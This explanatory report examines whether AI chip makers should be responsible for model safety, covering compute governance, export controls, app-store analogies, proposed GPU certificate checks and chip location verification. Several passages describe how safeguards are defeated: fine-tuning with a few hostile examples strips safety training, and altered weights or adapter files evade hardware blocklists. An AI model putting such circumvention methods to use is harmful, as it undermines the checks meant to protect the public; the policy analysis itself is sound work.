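# Should AI chip makers be responsible for the safety of the models that run on their chips?

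## How AI models depend on chips, and what duties a chip maker could have

AI chips are processors that do the large parallel calculations behind modern artificial intelligence. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images on screens. AI researchers adopted them around 2010 to 2012. A few companies design nearly all AI chips. The American company Nvidia is by far the largest, ahead of Google, AMD, Amazon and the Chinese firm Huawei. "Chip maker" usually means a company that designs and sells chips and leaves the manufacturing to a separate company, called a foundry.

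Every advanced AI model needs AI chips, both to be trained and to run. Some people therefore argue that chip makers should be responsible for the safety of the models, much as an app store is responsible for the apps it offers. Safety here mostly means preventing large-scale harm. It could come from people who misuse a model, say to design a pathogen or break into computers, or from a model that acts in ways nobody intended.

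Governments already place some duties on chip makers, nearly all through export controls, the rules on which goods may go to which countries and users. A chip maker can obey all of these rules and still sell ten thousand chips to a domestic buyer who trains a dangerous model.

### Training, inference and open weights

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a program that uses them. In training, the developer runs huge amounts of data through the program and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the amount of calculation this takes, known as compute, depends on the size of the model, the amount of data, how often the training reuses that data and the training method. Using the finished model is called inference.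 Someone types a question, and the chips calculate an answer word by word. One training run needs far more compute than one answer, but there are so many answers that inference takes up most AI compute overall. Amazon's cloud business once put inference at 90% of its own AI workload.

Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, while others publish them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, uses "open-weight" for a model whose trained weights anybody can download, run and adapt without going back to the developer. Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning it, a short extra round of training on a small set of examples, which can cheaply undo the developer's safety work. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten hostile examples and less than 20 cents were enough. The experiment also worked on a private model, through the fine-tuning service that its developer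 sold. With open weights, though, the developer has no part in the process, and the smaller open models run on ordinary consumer hardware. Even if a chip maker had approved a model, a customer could be running an altered version the next day, on the same chips and with no visible change in the amount of compute.

### One chip from design to user

Nvidia's engineers design the circuits of a data-centre GPU and send the design to a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chip with lithography machines that only ASML can supply. A server maker then mounts the chip in a machine with other GPUs. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, but the research group Epoch AI finds that most come from other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro. A chip of the generation that Nvidia sold from late 2022 cost about $25,000 on average, based on round totals that Nvidia's chief executive gave in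 2025. A current rack of 72 GPUs costs roughly $3 million.

The buyer is most often a cloud provider, which rents out computing power. In Nvidia's latest quarter, the largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, while AI developers and neoclouds (newer cloud providers that specialise in AI chips) bought $47.5 billion, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* by the investor Tunguz (2026). Developers mostly rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of what they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave. People who use the models have probably never thought about which chips run them.

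By then the chip has passed through several hands, and knowledge and control have spread out along the way.

| Party | What it still controls | What it can know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | New versions of the firmware and driver | Its direct customers; what each chip is capable of |
| Foundry | Nothing | How many chips it made, and for whom |
| Server maker | Repairs and warranty | Who bought the server, and the delivery address |
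| Cloud provider | Power, network and access | Who pays, how many chips they use and for how long |
| Developer | The model, its training data and its safeguards | What the model can do, as far as tests reveal it |
| User | The requests, and what happens to the answers | The purpose |

Nvidia keeps some control over the chips it has sold because it writes their firmware and driver and releases new versions of both for years. Firmware is the low-level software inside the chip that starts it up and manages things like power and speed. The driver is the software through which a computer uses the chip. For example, when a developer's program gives an order to multiply two tables of numbers, the driver turns that order into instructions for that particular GPU. By updating this software, Nvidia could add a built-in control, meaning any function that reports on or restricts how someone uses the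 chip, even to chips it sold long ago. But the owner has to install the update, and a data centre with no outside connection can keep using the old version.

Not every chip takes this route. Google designs its own AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), with the chip company Broadcom, which does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Google puts most of them in its own data centres and trains its own models on them, so it is chip maker, cloud provider and developer at once. Anthropic is moving the same way and is helping to design its own chips for inference, as Martindale (2026) reported in August in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*. A duty on "chip makers" would therefore mean different work for different companies. Google could meet it internally, while Nvidia would have to deal with models it has never seen, run by companies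 two or three sales removed from it.

### Why regulators look at compute

Besides compute, a developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because regulators can detect and count it, access to it can be withheld, and it comes from very few suppliers. In their view, the other inputs lack these properties or have them only in part.

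Counting is the simplest to show, since computing power can be added up in a way that a research team's talent can't. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025, told developers to notify the government of any training run above 10^26 operations. An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a real run gets 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14, one chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, to reach the threshold, while 29,000 chips would need about 100 days.

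The same example shows why large-scale compute is hard to hide. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 29,000 of them draw up to about 20 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, estimates that a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. The site would therefore draw up to about 40 megawatts, which requires buildings, cooling and a substantial grid connection.

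Withholding works because a chip is a physical object that only so many people can use at a time. A published algorithm or set of weights can be copied freely, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. Whoever has the chip can always shut others out, if necessary by unplugging the network or the power. Once a chip is sold, the cloud provider or another owner has that power, and the chip maker loses it unless it has built in a control beforehand.

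Chip makers draw particular attention because their market is concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90%, a 2023 figure that people still repeat. It excludes TPUs and other chips that are not GPUs, and the market has since changed. Epoch AI instead measures computing power in H100 equivalents, dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. By this measure, a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs equal about 2.3 million H100s. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart that uses these units, shows that Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total for the companies included. Google followed with 976,000 (about 22%), then AMD with 226,000 and Amazon with 221,000 (about 5% each), and Huawei with 132,000 (about 3%).

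Newer figures are close to this. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives Nvidia about 70% of the AI chip market, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), from November, gives it about three-fifths of AI computing power. None of these numbers is exact, because chip companies do not consistently publish their sales. Most of Epoch AI's ranges span a factor of about two, and the group has least confidence in its estimates for Amazon. Still, a rule that bound only Nvidia would probably miss roughly a third of new computing power, most of it from Google's chips.

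Ownership of AI chips is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone holds around a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share comes from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. So a regulator that wants to deal with only a few companies can find them among chip owners as well as chip designers.

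Sastry and colleagues caution that the amount of compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, that some narrow models may be dangerous with very little of it, and that a copy of a finished model can run on so few chips that nobody would notice. They rate compute high on all four properties, but they rate trained models as hard to detect and count. This supports keeping track of where the chips are and who has them much more strongly than it supports expecting a chip maker to know what the models on them are like.

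### Five duties, and which of them exist

"Responsibility" can mean at least five things here, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

A chip maker could have a duty to know its customers, which means finding out who a buyer is, and whether the buyer is acting for somebody else, before it ships anything. Export controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs in the United States, already require a version of this. BIS rules from October 2022 prohibited the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. BIS updated the rules a year later, and its newest rule dates from November 2026. Export controls mostly don't cover ordinary sales within the United States. Many GPUs also go through server makers, so the company that Nvidia checks is often not the one that ends up with the chip.

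A chip maker could also have a separate duty to know where its chips are, since they can be moved after delivery. Diversion means moving a chip to a user or country it was not authorised for, and Gomes lists export penalties for suppliers and middlemen who take part in it. Traditional export law mainly covers the destination when the goods leave and any later re-export. But an AI chip probably stays in use for three to six years, so its delivery address is weak evidence of where it is in the fourth year. This is why there is interest in location verification, which estimates where a chip is from the time its signals take to reach known servers.

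A chip maker could also have a duty to limit what customers do with its chips. Sastry and colleagues describe a physical cap on the connections between chips, which would prevent a buyer from joining enough of them for a very large training run. Existing export rules come close to imposing such a duty in two ways. They forbid a seller to supply goods that it knows are for a nuclear or missile programme, but this only checks the buyer's purpose at the time of sale and doesn't change the chip itself. They also set performance ceilings, and Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for China, including the H20, which it began to ship in February 2024. However, the H20's lower speed affects all uses, from modelling proteins to writing malware.

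A duty to check a model before it runs would go much further. The chip maker, or some function in the chip, would have to identify the model and refuse to run it if it lacked approval. Where the law requires checks on models, the duty falls on the developer. Executive Order 14110 required developers to share the results of their safety tests. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the company that provides it has extra obligations.

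Last, a chip maker could have to pay for harm that a model does, even when the chip itself works properly. Like any manufacturer, it is already liable for defects in its own goods, such as a chip that overheats and starts a fire. The EU's new product liability directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026. Gomes's table of risks and legal remedies assigns liability under that directive to the companies that deploy modified models. The table's liability column mentions chip suppliers only in connection with the evasion of export rules.

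Parts of the duties on customers and location already exist, for the sake of export policy. The other three duties, to inspect models, restrict lawful uses and pay for what a model did, appear to be only proposals. The government measures on compute that Sastry and colleagues reviewed in early 2024 were investment, subsidised access, export controls and reporting thresholds, and none of them imposed any of these three duties on a chip maker. Gomes's table, two years later, contains no such law either, though it is hard to prove that no country has one.

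There are four positions in the debate over these duties. Some people think chip makers should decide which models may run on their chips, as app stores decide which apps to carry. Others take the more modest view that chip makers should build in a few narrow checks that outsiders can verify, such as where a chip is, and leave the judging of models to others. Opponents of both views think a chip should serve its owner and have no function that reports on or restricts its users. A fourth group thinks the duties belong to developers, who know the model, and to cloud providers, who know the customer and can switch the machines off.

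## The view that chip makers should act as gatekeepers, as app stores do

The case for gatekeeping starts with open-weight models. When a developer keeps its weights private, every request passes through servers it owns or rents, so it can filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious behaviour over a long conversation and close the account. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, posted in 2026 on the forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that most of these safeguards require control of the server. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines can avoid them. The safety training in the weights remains, but fine-tuning can cheaply undo it. The author argues that government review doesn't solve this problem either, because so far it has covered private models from American companies, while most of the best open-weight models come from China.

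A downloaded model needs a chip to run on, even when no other company is still involved. This is the best argument for making chip makers gatekeepers, meaning companies that decide what may run on a system they control. Supporters don't have to believe that Nvidia knows anything about AI safety, only that the chip is the last place where a check could happen.

### Three versions of the proposal

The mildest version of this view would make safety promises a condition of buying chips. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection AI, suggested this to the Financial Times in 2023 (Gordon, 2023, *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint'*). He wanted the US government to require every buyer of Nvidia chips to accept at least the promises that seven AI companies had made at the White House that July. Those companies, which included Google, Microsoft,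 Meta and OpenAI, had promised to test their models rigorously before release, invest in cybersecurity and develop ways of showing that AI had produced a piece of content. Since they had already made these promises, the requirement would have mattered most for companies that hadn't, particularly those abroad. Suleyman said the chips would allow the United States "to impose itself on all other actors".

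This plan would not change the chip. Nvidia would have buyers sign the promises and would presumably stop selling to any buyer who broke them, but someone would first have to notice the breach. The signer would also be the chip's first buyer, who is often not the model's developer.

The most sweeping version of this view is an answer on LessWrong that suggested making Nvidia "directly responsible" for the models on its GPUs, as Apple feels responsible for its App Store. It was posted in a follow-up thread to *Share AI Safety Ideas* (ank, 2025), which had invited forum readers in February 2025 to post proposals, however half-baked. GPU makers would send out lists of forbidden models with their firmware updates, and switch to lists of allowed models if the forbidden ones became too numerous. New GPUs would be sealed so that models running inside could output only text or pictures and couldn't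 reach the internet or other programs. A longer version, posted in reply to critics, adds a deadline for handing in old GPUs, after which they would stop working. New GPUs would have to connect every few days to a central server, perhaps run by an international agency.

This author also argues that Nvidia would have financial reasons to agree. It could take 15 to 30% of what commercial developers such as OpenAI earn from their models, as Apple does with apps, while free models would stay free. Replacing all the GPUs could double its business.

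A GPU can recognise a forbidden model only by some fixed feature of the file, so a user can evade a list of forbidden models by changing a few weights slightly. One critic on the forum pointed out that lists of forbidden software and websites have always been easy to get around. A list of allowed models prevents this, because an altered file fails the check automatically, but it also blocks every new model until somebody approves it, including one a student makes for homework.

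The 2026 forum post aims to keep the strength of the allowed list without that drawback by replacing the list with certificates, which only dangerously capable models would need. The author gives ASL-3 as an example of a threshold. This is a level in the developer Anthropic's safety policy for models that could, for instance, give real help to someone making a biological weapon. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, an earlier forum proposal, also covers only very large deployments, and its author thinks a small research group would almost never encounter the system.

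### How a safety certificate would work

The scheme is modelled on web certificates. When a browser opens a bank's website, the site sends a certificate, a file signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. The authority signs it with a private key, a number that only the authority has. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the file, but can't forge a signature. Browsers come with the public keys of the authorities they accept and show a warning if a site has no valid certificate.

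The post leaves most of the mechanics for AI models open. If they followed the web closely, they would go roughly like this:

1. A developer finishes a model and submits it to a certificate authority, which could be a government agency, an international body or a private laboratory.
2. The authority tests the model against a safety standard.
3. If the model passes, the authority calculates a hash of its weights. A hash is a short number computed from an entire file, and changing even one weight gives a completely different hash.
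4. The authority writes the hash, the developer's name and an expiry date into a certificate and signs it with its private key.
5. The developer publishes the certificate together with the weights.
6. A customer's program asks the GPU to load the model. The driver, or the firmware in the chip, computes the hash again from the weights it has received, compares it with the one in the certificate and checks the signature.
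7. If everything matches and the authority hasn't withdrawn the certificate, the weights go into the GPU's memory and the model runs. Otherwise the program gets an error message.

The sixth step takes little computation. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. A processor core that hashes 2 gigabytes a second would need about 500 seconds to hash it, and 64 cores splitting the file would need about eight. That delay would be negligible for a server that loads the model once and then runs it for a week.

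The second step is a problem because nobody has a dependable test for whether a model is safe. The post's author admits this and suggests that the authority could instead confirm that a file is the one a known developer released, with its safety training intact. The GPU would then refuse to run altered versions.

This substitute is closer to how the web uses certificates than the original idea is. An authority such as Let's Encrypt, the post's example, automatically checks that the applicant controls a web address. It does not check whether the site is honest, so a fraudulent shop can get a certificate as easily as a bank can. The web is therefore a good precedent for certificates of origin but not for certificates of safety.

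A certificate of origin would block copies of a model whose safety training has been removed, but not a model that never had any, unless the authority refused to deal with its developer. It would also block harmless adaptations. The capability threshold exempts hobbyists with small models, but a hospital that fine-tunes a powerful model on its own records would need a new certificate for each version, since each has a new hash. Users could also easily avoid the check with fine-tuning methods that leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small extra file, unless the GPU required a certificate for that file too. To apply any of these checks, the GPU would first have to detect that the numbers it is loading belong to a powerful AI model, which is difficult.

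The post suggests putting the check in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. New GPUs tend to work only with recent versions of CUDA, so Nvidia could add the check to the next version, and the largest future models, which run efficiently only on new GPUs, would have to pass it. The author accepts that people could still run them on clusters of older GPUs, more slowly and at a higher cost. A bigger weakness is that CUDA runs on the customer's computer, so the customer can tamper with it. A commenter therefore recommended building the check into the chip, as Apple has done with the processors in its phones.

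Nvidia already has some of the technology a gatekeeper would need. Some of its GPUs can produce an attestation, a signed statement about their own state, and the hosting company Tinfoil uses this to assure customers that it can't read their conversations with a model. One commenter relayed an expert's opinion that Nvidia's version has probably had little testing and may well contain a flaw. Apple's version has been in use for many years, and according to the commenter, nobody has published a way to break into a recent iPhone with up-to-date software, even though doing so would bring a lot of prestige. That is evidence against the common belief that all protections of this kind are soon broken.

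The post's author has built a proof of concept with SEV-SNP, a security feature of AMD's server processors. The author chose these general-purpose processors, which sit next to the GPUs, because outsiders can't modify CUDA. A version for Nvidia's GPUs would need Nvidia's cooperation. The author considers economic incentives and industry agreement bigger open questions than the technology.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a related design, in which chips carry out operations only if they have a licence. A regulator could use such licences to enforce safety rules on the owner of the chips without having to judge each file. The paper lists protection against tampering as an unsolved problem, with attackers that may include states. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* says that the equipment is "in the hands of the enemy",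 so nothing can protect it forever. It suggests that good hardware could still make an attack tedious, and that careful tracking of shipments could make it difficult to collect hundreds of thousands of GPUs for misuse.

### How app stores control what runs

Apple's control over iPhone apps depends on the same kind of signature. A developer registers with Apple, agrees to its rules and uploads an app. Software and human reviewers examine the app, and if it passes, Apple signs it and lists it in the App Store. The phone checks the signature before opening the app, so an altered copy won't start. If a problem comes up later, Apple can remove the app from the store, close the developer's account and withdraw the permission to sign. Apple charges a commission on digital sales, which pays for all this and brings in a great deal more.

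Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 9.1 million App Store submissions in 2025, or about 25,000 a day, and rejected over 2 million of them, about 22%. Nearly 800,000 of the rejected submissions were updates to existing apps, which also have to pass review. Apple rejected more than 443,000 submissions over privacy and over 371,000 because they were copies, spam or otherwise misleading. It also closed 193,000 developer accounts over suspected fraud.

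Google runs a similar system for its Play store. In 2025 it kept out more than 1.75 million apps and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. It runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app and repeats checks after publication. The year before, it had blocked 2.36 million apps, according to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*. Google says the number fell because its defences discourage people from trying to publish bad apps. The number would also fall if more bad apps got through, and the published figures don't rule that out.

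Some harmful apps do get through review. In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something innocent, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and then turned into tools for financial fraud, and that number covers only the ones it found. Signing an app's file does little to prevent this, because the app can fetch new content or instructions from the developer's server after it has passed. AI models have a similar weakness, because a user can change a model's instructions, the programs it can operate and the purpose it is used for without changing the weights that the authority certified.

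Still, a filter that stops 2 million submissions a year is worth having even if it misses 59,000, which supports the gatekeeper view. A certificate authority for dangerously capable models would also have far fewer files to review than Apple does, perhaps hundreds a year if adapted versions are rare. But it would lack a good idea of what to look for, whereas an Apple reviewer can see that a calculator app doesn't need to read the user's contacts.

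### What the law does to app stores

Lawmakers are weakening app stores' control over developers through competition law, even as child-protection laws require the stores to check more people.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act uses "gatekeeper" as a legal term for the largest digital platforms and forbids them to lock in the businesses that depend on them. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* lists what the company has allowed there since 2024 to comply with it, including other payment systems, rival app stores and downloads straight from a developer's website. The European Commission still fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for its rules on telling customers about offers outside the App Store, as SCL's *European Commission issues Apple with fine under Digital Markets Act* (2025) reported. The Commission also objected, in a preliminary finding, to Apple's terms for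 apps from other sources. Apple appealed against the fine but still had to change its rules or risk further penalties, which could have exceeded €50 million a day according to The Star's *EU 'welcomes' Apple steps to comply with digital rules* (2026).

Apple (2026) gave way in August 2026 and announced a single set of terms for the EU, in force since 1 October. 9to5Mac reported that the Commission welcomed them. The commission on a digital purchase now depends on how the app reaches the customer and how the customer pays:

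| Route | Standard rate | Reduced rate for smaller and certain other developers |
|---|---|---|
| App Store, with Apple's payment system | 26% | 15% |
| App Store, with another payment system in the app | 20% | 10% |
| App Store, with a link to an outside website | 15% | 10% |
| Another app store or the developer's website | 5% | none |

Apple keeps €2.60 of a €10 purchase in the first case and 50 cents in the last. It still puts every app, including those sold outside its store, through notarization, a basic review of whether the app works and whether it poses a serious threat. European regulators have thus ended the store's exclusivity and lowered Apple's fees while leaving the safety check in place. This is probably the most useful fact in the history of app stores for the gatekeeper view, because it shows that a company can check software without being the only one that sells it.

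In the United States the pressure has come from a private lawsuit, which Epic Games filed in 2020 after Apple removed Epic's game Fortnite from the App Store. The courts let Apple keep its store exclusive, but in 2021 a judge ordered the company to let developers direct customers to cheaper ways to pay. Apple then charged a 27% commission on purchases made through such links. Constantin (2026), in *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*, reports that the lower courts found that this wilfully defied the order. The Supreme Court agreed on 30 June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal, and its calendar lists the argument for 11 January 2027.

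Apple's appeal is about when a court may hold a company in contempt. Apple says it should not be punished for violating the "spirit" of an order, according to Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*. The trial judge is separately deciding how much Apple may charge for outside purchases. Epic Games' *Opposition to Request for Administrative Stay* (2026) says the judge has to base the figure on the costs Apple must incur to handle the links. Apple has proposed 15%, or 5% for small businesses, according to Tsai's *Apple Proposes 15% External Purchase Fee* (2026). When the Supreme Court refused to pause the case in May, Apple had to allow the links without any commission, according to Gadget Hacks' *Supreme Court Denies Apple Epic Games Stay*.

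In November a coalition of 32 states and the District of Columbia, led by Utah, asked the Supreme Court to uphold the contempt ruling. Levytam (2026), in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, names Spotify and Microsoft among the companies on the same side. Utah was also the first state to pass a law requiring app stores to check ages. Its App Store Accountability Act of 2025 requires a store to establish each account holder's age group, link a minor's account to a parent's and get the parent's consent before the minor downloads an app. Texas and Louisiana passed similar laws the same year. A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, days before it was to take effect, and compared it to making every bookshop check each customer's age at the door. Later appeals or amendments may have changed these laws' status.

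Utah's lawsuit against Apple is consistent with its age law. The lawsuit is about what Apple charges and how it treats competitors, while the age law uses Apple's position for a narrow task with a factual answer. None of these laws requires the store to guarantee that apps are harmless. If lawmakers approached chips the same way, they might well accept a narrow check in the hardware, but they would be much less likely to accept a chip maker that picks the models and takes a share of the revenue.

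The 15 to 30% commission in the LessWrong proposal is the part most open to legal challenge, because it copies rates that Apple has had to lower in Europe and is defending in court in America. The Digital Markets Act covers app stores, operating systems and cloud computing, among other services, but not chips. Ordinary competition law still applies to chip makers. Nvidia, the dominant supplier, also invests in AI developers, including, in the past, Suleyman's Inflection AI. If it could refuse models, it could block models from companies that compete with those it has invested in.

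Some people object to anyone holding this power. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or even counterproductive, because they would concentrate power in a way that can't last. This objection is stronger against a certificate scheme than against an app store. A developer whom Apple rejects can still publish on the web or for Android, but if every GPU required the same authority's signature, a rejected model could run almost nowhere.

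### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Apple and Nvidia both keep updating the software of products they sold years ago, and could use those updates to introduce a check. But Nvidia has less control over whether its updates are installed, because a data-centre operator can skip a new driver, while most people let their phones update themselves. The comparison therefore works better for new chips, since the maker can put the check in before the sale, than for the millions already in use.

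Apple also sees the product, because developers send it the app and its reviewers can try it out. Models go from the developer to the customer without passing through Nvidia. Under the certificate scheme, an outside authority reviews the model, and Nvidia only has to make the lock. That is more sensible than asking a hardware company to judge models, but it means the chip maker doesn't review the product, which is the main thing an app store does.

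App reviewers get help from the phone's operating system, which puts the camera, contacts and location behind separate permissions. Google says it prevented more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data in 2025. A GPU has no such permissions. It multiplies numbers, and programs elsewhere in the computer determine whether the results are used to write a letter or attack a power station. The sealed GPU in the LessWrong proposal is meant to create a similar boundary, but it would also prevent AI agents from searching the web, writing and testing software or filling in forms, which are a large part of what customers now buy the chips for. A person could still read the model's output and carry out the attack by hand.

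An app store can remove an app much more easily than a chip maker could remove a model. Once Apple takes an app off its store, no new users can get it there, and Google's scanner can warn users about an app already on their phones or block it. Published weights stay on whatever computers people have copied them to. A certificate authority could withdraw a model's certificate, but a GPU without a network connection would not receive the update. Certificates could instead expire after a few days unless the authority renewed them. This would work on disconnected machines too, provided that nobody could set their clocks back, but a fault at the authority could then stop every certified model in the world at about the same time, including the ones that hospitals and banks depend on.

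Apple and Google also know, at least nominally, who their stores' developers are. Apple refused more than 138,000 developer registrations in 2025, and Google is extending identity checks to developers who distribute Android apps outside its store. The original developer of a major open-weight model is usually a well-known company, so an authority could identify it too. The people who modify the model often publish under a pseudonym or don't publish at all. They have no contract with Nvidia and no account that it could close.

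Gatekeeping works less well when people can go around the gatekeeper. On most of the world's iPhones, people can install apps only through the App Store. Android allows other sources, and in 2025 Google's scanner found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside the Play store. That is about fifteen times the number of apps Google kept out of the store, although the two figures measure different things. Google also only recommends that users keep the scanner on. If Nvidia were the only chip maker that had to check certificates, people could similarly switch to Google's TPUs or AMD's GPUs.

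Defenders have a good answer here, which is to bind all American chip makers by law. Huawei was the only non-American company in Voronoi's figures for the end of 2025, with about 3% of the computing power shipped, so a US law could have reached the other 97%. That share would not be permanent, because Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models, and American locks on chips used abroad would give them and their customers one more reason to buy from Huawei. The older chips would also remain unless governments collected them, and it is hard to imagine a programme to take working equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars from its owners.

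The biggest difference between an app store and a check built into a chip is whether the device's owner wants it. An app store mostly protects phone owners from apps, so they are happy to have it, whereas a certificate check on a GPU would protect other people from the GPU's owner. In the cases that matter most, the owner is the attacker and has physical access to the chip and as much time as needed to defeat the check.

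A game console is a closer comparison to an AI chip than a phone is, because its maker has to defend it against customers who want to play pirated games. Many colour photocopiers are closer still, because they block the copying of banknotes to protect people other than the copier's owner. Copiers can detect banknotes easily because central banks print a special pattern on them. But nobody who builds a model for an attack would mark it as dangerous, so the certificate scheme has to require harmless models to carry the mark, which puts the burden on people who have done nothing wrong.

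The defenders' best reply is to give up most of the app store model and keep the notarization. An independent authority would issue the certificates, no chip maker would take a commission, the duty would cover all makers under US law, and only the most capable models would need to apply. They can add that the check doesn't have to be perfect, since Apple's isn't and nobody proposes to abolish it. An attacker who has to find old GPUs, or break the protection on new ones, loses time and money and may give up.

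The hardware needs of very large models support this reply. The trillion-weight model from the earlier example takes up one terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 13 H100s, which cost about $325,000 at $25,000 each. Compressed versions need less memory, and smaller models keep getting better, so this cost will fall. For now, though, few private attackers own such a machine, and most would rent one in a cloud provider's data centre. The provider could then ask for the certificate itself, with no lock in the chip.

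## The view that chip makers should build in limited, verifiable checks

Supporters of this middle position want chip makers to build in a few functions that report facts, such as which country a chip is in or how much computation it has done. Chip companies are badly placed to judge which models are safe, so they would not have to. Governments would decide which results are acceptable and what happens when one isn't. Chip makers would be responsible only for whether the functions work as described.

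The results of these checks have to be verifiable, which means that an outsider who trusts neither the chip maker nor the chips' owner can confirm them. A customer's word is not enough, because a smuggler would lie about where the chips are.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see a stronger need for hardware checks in agreements between countries than within one country, where a trusted intermediary such as a cloud provider could check how people use its chips instead. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, for example, each would want proof that the other was keeping to the limit, but neither would let the other look closely at its AI programmes. A function in the chip could, in principle, confirm compliance without revealing anything else.

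Some of these functions are much closer to working than others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms from the published literature on a scale from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". Near-term mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, while those that require R&D are plausible but have no working prototype. Where published assessments disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious one. The table shows four mechanisms that would normally need the chip maker's help.

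| Mechanism | What it can establish | What it needs | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | A secret key in the chip, software that answers messages, a few dozen servers | Near-term in software; requires R&D if built into well-protected hardware |
| Expiring licence | That an authority recently approved the chip's continued use | A secure unit in the chip that checks signatures | Near-term with today's commercial security features; requires R&D to withstand a hostile government |
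| Embedded off-switch | Nothing by itself; it enforces a licence | Thousands of small circuits in a newly designed chip | Requires R&D |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | How much calculation a chip did, on which data, and whether this followed agreed rules | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure | Requires R&D |

### Location verification

Location verification is the most developed of the four. BIS has so few resources that cracking down on smuggling has proved almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Its officials can't visit every foreign data centre, but a server could check the locations of thousands of chips a day.

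Satellite navigation would be the obvious method. However, the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and they are too easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main proposals instead measure how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key, different for each chip, into the hardware and keeps a list of the matching public keys.
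2. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the reply came from that particular chip. Since the number was new, nobody can have prepared the reply in advance.
5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
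6. Other landmark servers do the same, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all their circles overlap.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives 1 millisecond after the request was sent, the signal had at most half a millisecond to travel each way, so the chip is within about 100 km of the sender. The limit in kilometres is 100 times the round trip in milliseconds.

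Suppose an exporter has a licence to send chips to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the nearest landmark server is in neighbouring Singapore. A chip that responds in 1 millisecond could be in Johor or Singapore. It can't be in China, because even Hainan, in the far south, is nearly 2,000 km away, and a response from there would take about 20 milliseconds. A cautious regulator might assume that the signal travelled part of the way by radio, which is faster than fibre and covers almost 300 km per millisecond. The chip could then be up to 150 km from the server, which still rules out China.

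A slow reply is much less informative. If the chip that should be in Johor takes 25 milliseconds to answer, it may be in China, or the message may have taken an indirect cable route, waited in a busy router or reached the chip while it was occupied. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius. The method can therefore show that a chip is where it should be, but not that it is somewhere else. Officials would have to follow up on a slow reply, perhaps by repeating the check or sending an inspector.

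Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). By the arithmetic above, that corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is usually enough to identify the country, but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart.

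A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it or what it is running. A company in China can rent chips in Johor over the internet, and those chips would all pass the location check.

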